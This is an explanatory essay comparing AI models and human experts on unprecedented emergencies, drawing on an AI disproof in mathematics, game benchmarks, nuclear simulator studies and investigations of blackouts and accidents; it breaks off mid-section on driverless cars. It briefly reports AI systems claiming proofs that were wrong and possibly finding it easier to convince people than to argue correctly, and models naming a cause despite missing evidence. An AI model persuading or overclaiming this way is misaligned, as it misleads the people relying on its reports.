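Erdős used a square grid. Two grid points are √65 apart if one is 8 steps across and 1 step up from the other, or 7 across and 4 up, because 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². Some numbers are the sum of two squares in many more ways. Shrinking the grid until the square root of such a number becomes the unit distance gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

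An OpenAI model proved them wrong by showing that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) unit pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, published a simplified proof with comments. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version that assumes two older published results.

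The proof combines discrete geometry, which studies arrangements of points and shapes, with algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary integers. Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, and these numbers form one such system. The model replaced this system with a sequence of increasingly complicated ones, using the same set of ordinary prime numbers throughout. Those primes split into more factors in each successive system, which produces many more numbers of size exactly 1 and therefore many more pairs of points at distance 1.

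Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, trace the main ideas in the model's disproof to earlier work by number theorists. Other researchers had used similar sequences of number systems to design codes and pack spheres, and Erdős's original grid had already linked number theory to geometry. The new step was to let the number systems grow more complicated without limit in this problem. The model therefore extended an existing connection much further than anyone had before.

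In the same paper, Sawin explains why people may have missed it. The natural first attempt is to pick one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Every system gives Erdős's old bound this way, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the complexity, but he found the idea intimidating and made no progress. Thomas Bloom adds that, to succeed, a mathematician would have had to doubt Erdős, believe in this route and know the relevant number theory.

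Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof, but that without the proof nobody had a reason to assemble them. In an emergency, a control room can't assemble specialists from several fields within a few minutes. A model that already has knowledge of all those fields avoids this delay, even if it reasons no better than the specialists would.

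W. T. Gowers estimates the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The list for this proof seems fairly short, beginning with "look for a counterexample". Gowers suspected that AI has an advantage on such problems because it knows a lot of mathematics and can spend time on unlikely ideas, but he also expected it to solve less easily explained problems soon. Later in 2026, Faisal notes, Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI is therefore probably not limited to proofs that need only a few hints.

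### A champion on a changed track

An older result suggests the opposite. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone controller that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed it because what it had learned did not carry over to the new track. Researchers have seen similar results in car-racing games.

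Such a controller learns only to turn readings about the drone's flight into commands. Its response to each reading is fixed once training ends, so if the track changes, it keeps responding as it learned to on the old one until engineers retrain it. The competition agent that did much worse when an opponent began disconnecting power lines had much the same problem.

A general model's internal settings usually stay fixed during a task too, but it can write down a hypothesis, test it and replace it. Given coding tools, GPT-6 Astra began one maze game by writing a program to find its way around. As the game changed, it added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

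These are different tasks, so the results do not show that a general model would have won the second race. A drone has to react in a fraction of a second, while a model playing the games can take as long as it needs. On a power grid, the automatic devices that act within milliseconds are more like the drone controller, and a general model in the control room would not make them any more flexible.

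### From checkable problems to emergencies

The games and the proof show that a system that learned from the past can solve a problem nobody has solved before, contrary to the principle behind the common view. This ability may not carry over to a failing power grid or water system, because the working conditions are very different.

Proofs and games allow many attempts and make success easy to recognise. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and mathematicians could check any proof it produced. A model that solved only one problem in twenty would be a very useful research tool if researchers could reliably reject the other nineteen answers. In a control room with one urgent problem and no such check, the same model would be wrong 95% of the time. Wood warns in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that a published success leaves out the times AI claimed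 a proof and was wrong, and that AI may often find it easier to convince people than to find a correct argument.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical but partly admiring assessment, Marcus (2026) expects the model to do best where people can verify its answers. Some parts of an emergency meet that condition. Operators can see within moments whether a voltage has returned to its normal range, so they can check an attempt to contain the damage more easily than a theory about the cause.

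ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test how models handle false readings. The rules are hidden, but the screen supplies all the information a player needs, so if a prediction disagrees with the screen, the player's theory must be wrong or incomplete. On a power grid, the theory might be right and a sensor broken, and an agent with habits learned in games could discard a correct diagnosis. The cloud tests did include missing evidence, and in one of them the older models nearly always named a cause anyway.

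ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test time pressure either, since nothing changes until the player acts. It only partly tests how a model handles the consequences of its actions. Because extra moves lower the score, a model has to learn from few experiments, which would help in an emergency. But every move counts the same, some games let the player undo a move, and losing harms nobody. Disconnecting one group of suspect inverters as a test would carry a small penalty in a game, but on a strained grid it could black out a district.

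The games also have a single goal, while an operator may have to choose between supplying a hospital and protecting equipment that would take months to replace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. If so, a perfect score on the games is weak evidence that the model would respect a priority nobody had time to state.

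Discovering rules and diagnosing familiar kinds of fault also seem to be partly separate skills. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was among the three best models in the cloud tests by Bi and colleagues, but ARC Prize lists it at 3.26% on ARC-AGI-3 in September and lists an October version at 5.81%. GPT-6 Astra, another of the three, scored almost 100%. The harness may explain some of that difference, but good results on known faults are not enough for a utility to conclude that a model can handle unknown ones.

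The new abilities should transfer more easily to forensic investigation than to real-time response. Investigators can test and discard wrong hypotheses, so their work is closer to mathematics, where a model can propose many unlikely connections between fields and people can keep only the one that proves correct.

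## Human experts tested on emergencies and distant knowledge

People commonly believe that human experts succeed in unprecedented emergencies, and that they do so by combining knowledge from unconnected fields. Much of the evidence on the first claim comes from control-room simulators and from studies of professionals who have to decide quickly, such as firefighters. Psychologists have tested the second claim mostly with puzzles in the laboratory.

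### Nuclear crews beyond their procedures

In an emergency, operators of a nuclear power plant follow written procedures that specify which instruments to check and what steps to take. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied what crews do when those procedures don't fully fit the accident. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants took part, usually of four or five people. Some were active operating crews, and others were made up of office staff with current operating licences. The researchers filmed the crews in training simulators and analysed 38 runs.

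In one accident, water from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system leaked into a low-pressure system. A relief valve sent some of this radioactive water to a tank inside the containment building, and the tank broke. The early symptoms looked like an ordinary leak inside the containment, so the crews followed the procedure for that kind of leak. Then a pipe in the low-pressure system burst in another building. The procedure's only guidance at that point was to identify and isolate the leak.

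Eight of the 11 crews worked out that one fault explained the symptoms in both buildings. Two wrongly concluded that there were two separate leaks, and one identified only an unspecified problem in the low-pressure system. Only five crews noticed a key alarm among the many that went off, and four of them identified the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four found the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker elsewhere in the plant, phoned to tell them about it or gave them a strong clue.

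One crew missed the alarm at first and found the fault without the phone call. They knew the tank had overheated and broken, so they searched the piping diagrams for everything that could flow into it. They first suspected the main pump seals. After checking that it would do no harm, they closed the line from the seals, but the pressure kept falling. They then read through a printout of earlier alarms, found the one they had missed, and traced a path by which water could flow backwards through leaking valves. By then, the reactor had been shut down for about 40 minutes. Another crew with the same evidence never found the fault.

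At the second plant, the low-pressure system broke at a heat exchanger, so radioactive water also got into a third system. A suitable procedure existed, but eight of the nine crews analysed could not reach it by following the written steps. Five crews realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because the reactor's pressure was falling fast but the humidity and pressure in the containment were not rising as they should have. Seven crews eventually traced the radioactive water in the third system to the low-pressure one, and five correctly identified the heat exchanger as the source.

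Some crews also had to reason about the procedures themselves. One crew caught a mistake in the text that would have sent it to the wrong procedure. Another got stuck in a loop. One procedure had it switch off a pump, which made the pressure fall, and the falling pressure sent it back to a procedure that had it switch the pump on again. A crew member worked out that if they left the pump off, the pressure would still be falling at the decisive step, and they could go on to cool the reactor. An expert on the procedures later suggested that a different way out would have been better.

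The crews did worse when they had to weigh one danger against another. In the other type of accident, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve leaked although its indicator read "closed", a combination that had occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979. At one plant, the crews were free to inject emergency water into the reactor if conditions got worse. This would have counteracted the leak but might have delayed the return of the lost water supply. Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and few appeared to consider the trade-off. Most waited until conditions met an explicit written criterion.

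In every scenario, at least one crew struggled to find the source of the problem and deal with it, but most crews did well. This supports the claim that experts can handle situations their instructions don't cover. The crews relied on detailed knowledge of one plant, such as which pipes connect, how a leak in one system changes the pressure in another, and why a procedure contains a certain step, so their success isn't evidence that experts handle such situations by combining unconnected fields. Roth and colleagues did not test anyone with broader but shallower knowledge, so their results can't show whether such a person would have helped.

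### Recognising a situation and imagining an action

Firefighters often have much less time than the nuclear crews did. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how commanders at fires make decisions, and expected to find that they compared two options. They usually considered only one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe the resulting model, called *recognition-primed decision*:

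1. The commander recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones, and a plausible action comes to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying out the action in the present situation.
3. If it seems to work, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to modify it, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if that fails.

The commanders in Klein's study had learned their patterns over more than ten years, from real fires and from thinking and talking about other fires. Chess masters, by one estimate, can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Kahneman and Klein both endorse the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

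The first step of this model therefore depends on past cases, as a trained predictor does. If a fire looks familiar but behaves differently, the action that comes to mind may be wrong for the same reason a demand forecast can be wrong in record cold.

The second step lets experts go beyond their past cases, because they can imagine a consequence they have never seen. The nuclear crews did something similar. In the first accident, ten of the 11 crews considered closing a valve that might stop the leak, although it wasn't in their procedure. Six decided to close it right away, some after checking that the system wasn't needed or that they could reopen the valve later. The other four waited, mostly because they had no written guidance. But people can imagine only the mechanisms they know about, so a grid operator who has never heard that inverters can disturb one another won't imagine that happening.

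### When to trust an expert's intuition

Although Kahneman is known for showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein for showing how well it can work, they agree on when to trust a professional's intuition. It should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the professional has had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, partly from signs that were the opposite of those in adults. Long-term political forecasters don't meet the first condition, and in a 15-year study highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers now broadly agree that expert judgement emerges only under conditions that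 can be specified.

An unprecedented emergency can meet the first condition and fail the second. The laws of physics still govern a power grid during the hypothetical inverter failure, so there may well be reliable early signs, but nobody has had a chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. A commander who can sense that an ordinary house is about to collapse has had no opportunity to learn how such a skyscraper behaves.

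Emergencies that are unprecedented only in size are a less extreme case. Much of what an operator learns from working through many cold days still applies on a colder one, until something changes abruptly, such as when heat pumps switch to electric coils.

Experts may not notice when a problem falls outside their expertise, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that many professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid bills well but be much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, an operator with an excellent record of balancing supply and demand could be confidently wrong about a software fault.

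On the other hand, Kahneman and Klein consider recognising that a situation is abnormal a mark of real expertise. Some doctors notice that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness, and then stop relying on intuition and search deliberately for the cause. The five nuclear crews that noticed the expected humidity and pressure were absent did much the same. They knew the obvious explanation was wrong before they had a better one. This ability may be the most useful thing experience contributes in a novel emergency, although it is no more guaranteed than novelty detection by a machine. In the other type of accident, for example, two of the crews that had to decide on the emergency injection attributed the signs of a leak to cooling they had caused themselves, and left the injection off.

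Simple statistical rules have often matched or beaten experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were more accurate than the experts in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. But Kahneman and Klein add that such rules need a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A novel emergency offers neither, so we can't infer much from these results about whether rules or experts would do better in one.

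### Noticing that distant knowledge applies

People can know what they need to solve a problem and still fail to use it. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked undergraduates how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only there.

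Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force but not under small groups, so the general sends small groups down different roads to reach the fortress at the same time. The story has nothing to do with medicine, but its solution works the same way.

| What students had read | Hint to use a story | Found the solution |
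|---|---|---|
| No story | None | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story, which they could reread | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory | No | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story alone, from memory | First no, then yes | 43% of 37, then 76% |

These figures include partial solutions. The two groups that memorised three stories recalled the fortress story about equally well, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 parts. The only difference was a sentence telling one group that one of the stories might help, but not which one. Most students in the other group didn't see that a story they had memorised minutes earlier applied to the problem. Gick and Holyoak think it likely that only one of those 15 students made the connection and used it unprompted.

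Bauernschmidt's later *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that a hint made students significantly more likely to solve the problem. Pedone (2001), summarizing the original experiments, identifies retrieving the story and noticing its relevance as the main obstacles. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people make such connections much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different on the surface, which is the kind of connection the common view expects experts to make.

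In one exception, Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people puzzles they couldn't solve, then later showed them useful cues without telling them the cues were relevant, and their performance improved. An engineer who is already stuck on a problem may therefore be more likely to recognise a useful idea from elsewhere. But Gick and Holyoak saw no such benefit when they let students try the ray problem before reading the fortress story.

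A distant analogy can also mislead. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students first thought of their own ways to capture the fortress. Some suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, and 42% of these students later proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the others. This would not work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Even a good analogy reduced the number of alternatives people considered. Students who had read the fortress story proposed 1.2 other solutions on average, compared with 2.1 for those who had read no story. Considering fewer alternatives in an emergency is an advantage if the analogy is right, but dangerous if it is wrong.

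The participants were students solving a puzzle outside their own subject, so experts may well do better. Someone who has spent years working on feedback in amplifiers might quickly recognize the same pattern in a group of inverters. But a real emergency is also harder in some ways, because experts remember far more than three stories and nobody can tell them that one of them contains the answer. A person who knows two fields could connect them, but these experiments give little reason to expect that the person will do so in time.

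### One expert or many

A group can use distant knowledge without any member having to combine two fields. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied contests in which companies published research problems for outside scientists to try to solve. The data covered 166 problems and more than 12,000 scientists. Scientists were more likely to provide a winning solution the further the problem was from their own field.

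This is probably the best evidence for the value of outsiders, but it doesn't show that a randomly chosen outsider would beat a specialist. The scientists chose which problems to attempt, and an outsider who entered probably had a promising idea. A winner also doesn't need to connect two fields in any deep way. A physicist might solve a chemical problem with a method that is routine in physics.

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who knows the right method. If each person independently has a 1% chance of knowing it, the chance that at least one does is 87% for 200 outsiders (1 − 0.99^200) and 5% for a crew of five. The group must then pick out the right proposal. A company can test the candidates in its laboratory, and investigators can test many proposals after a disaster, but operators in a control room cannot test many during an emergency.

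A small group can still do better than one person, even if its members have similar training. Five of the nuclear crews in the first accident began with an implausible explanation, and three of them later replaced it with a better one. In all three, the better explanation came from a crew member who had not proposed the first one. Roth and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that people correct someone else's hypothesis more easily than their own.

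Such corrections depend on people talking to one another. In one crew at the second plant, the shift supervisor noticed that the tank had broken but never mentioned it. The crew discovered the problem in the low-pressure system late, when an operator happened to see a strange reading during an unrelated step. Adding a specialist from another field would not have helped this crew much, because it wasn't using what its own members knew.

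### Stress and time pressure

Checking a first impression takes effort, and Kahneman and Klein point out that other demanding tasks interfere with this self-monitoring. An operator dealing with dozens of alarms is therefore less likely to question the first explanation that comes to mind. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The disaster led the navy to set up a research programme on decisions under stress.

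Nuclear crews had a similar problem with divided attention. In smaller, earlier studies with the same simulated leak, they did most of their diagnosing when the procedures kept them less busy. Roth and colleagues found that one of the hardest parts of the accident was pursuing the leak while moving quickly through the written steps. Nobody could isolate the leak once the low-pressure pipe had burst, so a crew that diagnosed the fault correctly but too slowly lost its best chance to contain the damage.

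Responding quickly seems to conflict with handling new situations. Experts decide fastest when they recognise a familiar pattern, but this works least well when the situation is new. Deliberate reasoning, such as following pipes on a diagram and testing one possible cause after another, can cope with new situations, but it took the most resourceful nuclear crew about 40 minutes. Operators may have that long when restoring a power grid, but may need to act sooner when a line is overloading.

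### What a simulator leaves out

The simulator sessions were probably less stressful than a real accident. The researchers asked the crews to act as if the events were real, but also told them that this was a research project and nobody was evaluating them. The crews knew that no one could get hurt. They may also have been more alert than usual, since people in a training session expect something to go wrong.

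A more basic limitation is that somebody had to think of each accident before the simulator could show it. The engineers chose the faults, adjusted the software to produce them and timed the symptoms so that the procedures would mislead the crews. The combinations were difficult and unfamiliar, but the individual faults were known, and the plants already had a procedure for leaks between the high-pressure and low-pressure systems. The tests therefore can't show how the same crews would handle a cause that nobody had considered. The grid simulators used to test AI agents couldn't include such a cause either.

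The designers had to accept two explanations for a fault they had created themselves. They had programmed a leak through two valves that are normally closed and without power. Seven of the 11 crews at the first plant thought of these valves, but most dismissed the idea because the valves were supposed to be closed, and only two crews had them checked. The training instructors considered a leak through a different set of valves at least as plausible, so the researchers counted both explanations as correct. In a real plant, only one explanation might have been true, and closing the wrong valve would not have stopped the leak.

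### Experts and AI on the same emergency

One early project did compare people with an AI program on a nuclear emergency. Before their main study, Roth and others gave two versions of the leak to the Cognitive Environment Simulation, a program that modelled how operators reason about a failing plant. Its developers found that the program and human crews used the same evidence and line of reasoning on the same events, but the program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly.

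The test was very small, with each event faced by only one crew of two training instructors rather than a full team of operators. The comparison was also uneven, because the crews had to carry out the emergency procedures while the program could concentrate on diagnosis. This may explain part of the program's advantage, and an AI system that only advises a control room could also concentrate on diagnosis.

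The program dates from before 1994 and has little in common with a current language model. None of the studies discussed so far has tested human experts and a current AI system on the same unprecedented infrastructure failure.

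## What investigations of real infrastructure failures show

A real failure can have a cause that nobody anticipated, unlike the faults in simulator studies and AI benchmarks. Official investigations reconstruct such failures, sometimes second by second, and establish how much time people had, what they knew and what they did. AI made decisions in only one of the five cases below, the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The other four are mainly evidence about people and automatic equipment that follows fixed rules.

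### Excess voltage in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The day was mild and sunny, with normal wind and solar power for the season, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe to spread through excessive voltage. In most large blackouts, lines overload and disconnect one after another.

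Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises it. A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line produces more than it absorbs and pushes the voltage up.

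Conventional power plants can adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. Under Spanish rules at the time, wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) gives an example in which the proportion is about one fifth. If these plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, they also absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, and the voltage rises.

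The trouble began half an hour before the collapse, when power started to swing back and forth through the grid. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes the first oscillation, at 12:03, to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, at 12:19, was a well-known swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. Spanish and French control rooms followed an agreed protocol. They reconnected ten transmission lines and reduced Spain's exports to France, and the oscillations died down. But each line now carried less current and absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose. It was still within the permitted range when the final sequence began:

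- **12:32:00 to 12:32:48.** Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Smaller ones cut theirs or disconnected, for unknown reasons, which removed another 208.
- **12:32:57.** High voltage disconnected a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 megawatts of generation that had been absorbing 165 megavars.
- **12:33:16.** Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz.
- **12:33:17 to 12:33:18.** Another 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces.
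- **12:33:19.** Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- **12:33:24.** The last link to France disconnected, and the whole system collapsed.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at other plants until their protective equipment disconnected them too. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, and some plants only had to stay connected up to that same level, so there was almost no margin between a permitted voltage and a mass disconnection. Some plants disconnected too early because they were set to do so at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

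### Whether anyone could have stopped it

Only 22 seconds passed between the disconnection near Granada and the loss of synchronism with the European grid. Control-room staff could lower the voltage with *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of these when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 about 58% of the total capacity was in use. But they had to switch the reactors manually, and there was no time to connect the rest. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. By then, only equipment that adjusts automatically could have limited the voltage.

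Only automatic defences could respond in the last seconds of the collapse, and those in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but could not stop it. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, in which the right response is to cut off some customers. Bialek explains that cutting off customers on 28 April lightened the load on the lines further and raised the voltage again. Equipment meant to protect each power plant from damage also spread the failure.

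Better automatic control might have prevented the cascade. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have stopped it, but that more *inertia* (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Albustami and Taha tested fast automatic adjustments on simulated grids. Their method predicted that 60 events could set off further disconnections, and it found an adequate adjustment for 34 of them. Those adjustments prevented further disconnections in the simulations for at least a second. In six of the 34 events, plants disconnected later unless the adjustment was larger, up to twice the original size. In most of the other 26, the voltage jumped too far before any device could react, so only a wider safety margin beforehand would have helped.

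People had their best chance to intervene earlier, in the ten minutes between the second oscillation and the final rise in voltage. Staff would have had to see that the steps they took to stop the oscillations had left the grid vulnerable to a different problem. Bialek describes the direct cause of the blackout as an overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage stability. Both are standard topics in power engineering, so someone who knew one system very well might have made the connection without drawing on an unrelated field.

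### A blackout that was new only in part

In *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, calls the blackout unforeseeable. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since the authorities are still deciding who was responsible. But its own technical report on the blackout describes earlier disconnections of railway transformers as a prelude to it. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, of Comillas university in Madrid, report that voltage swings on 22 April, six days before the blackout, disconnected ten railway substations and a refinery.

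The panel also noted that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe, and its recommendations begin with amended versions of two from the report on that incident. According to Balkan Green Energy News, ENTSO-E has since found that excessive voltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

Albustami and Taha distinguish the path of the failure from its mechanism. They think hardly anyone could have predicted the path, since it depended on two oscillations, the response to them, and missing data about small plants. But people could have seen the mechanism before the blackout by measuring the narrow margins, the fixed proportions and the slow manual switching. This makes the event a mixture of the two kinds of swan. Engineers knew the parts, but those in charge had apparently not considered how those parts were linked.

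The same two researchers built a screening program that calculates which single event could start such a cascade. On a simulated grid of 2,000 buses, it flagged 46 of 74 possible events, including all 33 that proved dangerous and the cut in renewable output that started the simulated blackout. It took under four minutes, so it would have been fast enough to run in the quiet interval before 12:32. But the researchers designed it after reading the panel's report, so the result doesn't show that anyone would have thought to run such a check in April 2025. The program also needs the voltage inside each plant, which grid operators often cannot see.

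### Restoring and explaining the Iberian grid

People could use much more judgement once the grid was dead. Red Eléctrica's staff carried out more than 7,000 remote switching operations. They began by restarting some Spanish power plants without outside electricity and bringing in power from France and Morocco. Several restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and staff then supplied those regions from their neighbours. Telephone links to some plants and local networks also broke down. Portugal had its grid back shortly after midnight and Spain at about four in the morning. People followed existing plans but had to change course when parts of them did not work.

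Explaining the blackout took far longer than restoring power. The panel first met on 12 May 2025 and published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026, after 16 meetings (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). It drew on specialists in oscillations, voltage control and protective equipment, data from two makers of solar inverters, and knowledge of market rules. The market rules were relevant because changes in trading schedules can make plants alter their output very quickly. Even so, Bialek notes that many of the disconnections remain unexplained because nobody recorded what the smallest generators did.

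### The valve that had stuck before

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, operators misread the situation even though they had hours to act. A relief valve opened, as it should, to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

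A second reading, the water level in the *pressurizer*, made the mistake worse. The valve sat on top of this tank, which controls the pressure in the cooling system. In an ordinary leak, the pressure and water level in the tank both fall. Here the pressure fell but the level rose, because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water towards the opening. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before they closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted.

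The *Report Of The President's Commission* (1979) on the accident at Three Mile Island concluded that equipment failures started what should have been a minor incident and that the operators made it serious. It also found that the operators' training had left them unprepared.

The failure was new to those operators, but it had happened elsewhere. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, in an event that began similarly. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His crew was also confused at first but closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at a small fraction of full power and needed much less cooling, so the better outcome doesn't prove the crew was better.

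Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at several plants from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The company had not told its customers. In a blog post that is very critical of the company, Devanney recounts how one of its engineers, Joe Kelly, suggested in November 1977 that it warn them. The training department dismissed the suggestion. Bert Dunn, the head of emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo in February 1978. The operators never received a clear instruction, which could have prevented the accident 13 months later.

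The explanation already existed within the same company and specialty, but the people who needed it did not have it. A present-day language model might be better than the operators at recognizing that falling pressure and a rising water level were compatible with a leak, because the physics is in textbooks. It would have had no more information about the earlier incidents than the operators had, unless somebody had given it the company's internal memos.

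### Improvised cooling at Fukushima Daini

The Fukushima Daini nuclear plant in Japan is a much better case for expert improvisation. On 11 March 2011, its four reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. A tsunami higher than the designers had planned for then flooded the seawater pumps that carried heat away, and three reactors lost their normal cooling. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the pressure around those reactors began to rise.

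The staff had about three days to restore cooling. They kept the fuel covered by pumping in water through a back-up route while other workers inspected the damage. Replacement motors arrived from elsewhere in Japan, and workers laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable from buildings that still had electricity, largely by hand. They had planned to start with the second reactor, but switched to the first when its pressure rose faster. By the evening of 14 March, cooling was running again at all three reactors.

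No procedure included that cable route, so this success supports the claim that experts can handle unprecedented emergencies. It is weaker evidence that experts do so by combining unrelated fields. The staff combined electrical work, pump repair and logistics, which are all part of running a power plant, and they relied on knowing which buildings still had power and which pumps mattered most.

They were also lucky that one power line from outside the plant survived and that the control rooms kept their lights and instruments. At Fukushima Daiichi, about 12 kilometres away and owned by the same company, most of the reactors lost almost all power. The staff there also improvised, with measures such as connecting car batteries to dead instruments, but three reactors melted down. The surviving equipment probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

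### A loose wire on the *Dali*

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it approached the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The crew had about four minutes to respond. They restored power, but a second blackout followed, and the ship drifted into one of the bridge's piers. The bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the first blackout to a single loose wire, which made a circuit breaker open unexpectedly (*Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts*, 2025). The breaker's control wires ran into terminals where a spring presses the bare tip of each wire against a metal contact (The Maritime Executive, 2025). On this wire, a band carrying an identification label sat too close to the tip and stopped the wire from going all the way in, so the spring could not hold it properly.

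The investigators first had to narrow the search from all the ship's wiring to one circuit. By June 2024 they had found an interruption in the control circuit of that breaker, and they removed the terminal block for laboratory examination. WorkBoat's *Loose wire was root cause of Baltimore bridge collapse* reports that they examined the electrical systems with industry experts. The NTSB announced the probable cause on 18 November 2025, almost 20 months after the accident. KSL's *Misplaced wire label, other mishaps likely caused collision, Baltimore bridge collapse* adds that the NTSB believes somebody probably misplaced the label when the ship was built. The connection had therefore held for about nine years before it failed.

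Finding the loose wire took patience, access and electrical expertise. Electricians have long known that loose connections cause power failures, but nobody knew that this wire was loose. Guessing the cause at the time would not have helped the crew much, since they needed power and steering back immediately and had no time to search. A pump that supplied fuel to the generators had not restarted automatically after the first blackout, which contributed to the second. The NTSB lists how the crew had set up the ship's machinery among the safety issues, along with the lack of specific guidance on inspecting this kind of wire terminal.

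The most useful action during those minutes was the pilot's radio call for help, which led police to stop traffic from driving onto the bridge. It required no diagnosis and probably saved many motorists. The highway workers were already on the bridge, however, and there was no quick way to warn them.

Explaining the whole disaster requires expertise from more fields than explaining the blackout. The NTSB also had to consider why one ship could destroy the bridge and why the warning did not reach the workers, which are questions for bridge engineers and emergency planners. Ships had brought down large bridges before, including the Sunshine Skyway in Florida in 1980, so the collision was a gray swan for the Key Bridge's owner, regardless of what caused it on board.

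### Driverless cars at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had prepared its cars to treat an intersection with a dead signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. When a car's software is uncertain, it can request that a person at a remote centre confirm what the car should do.

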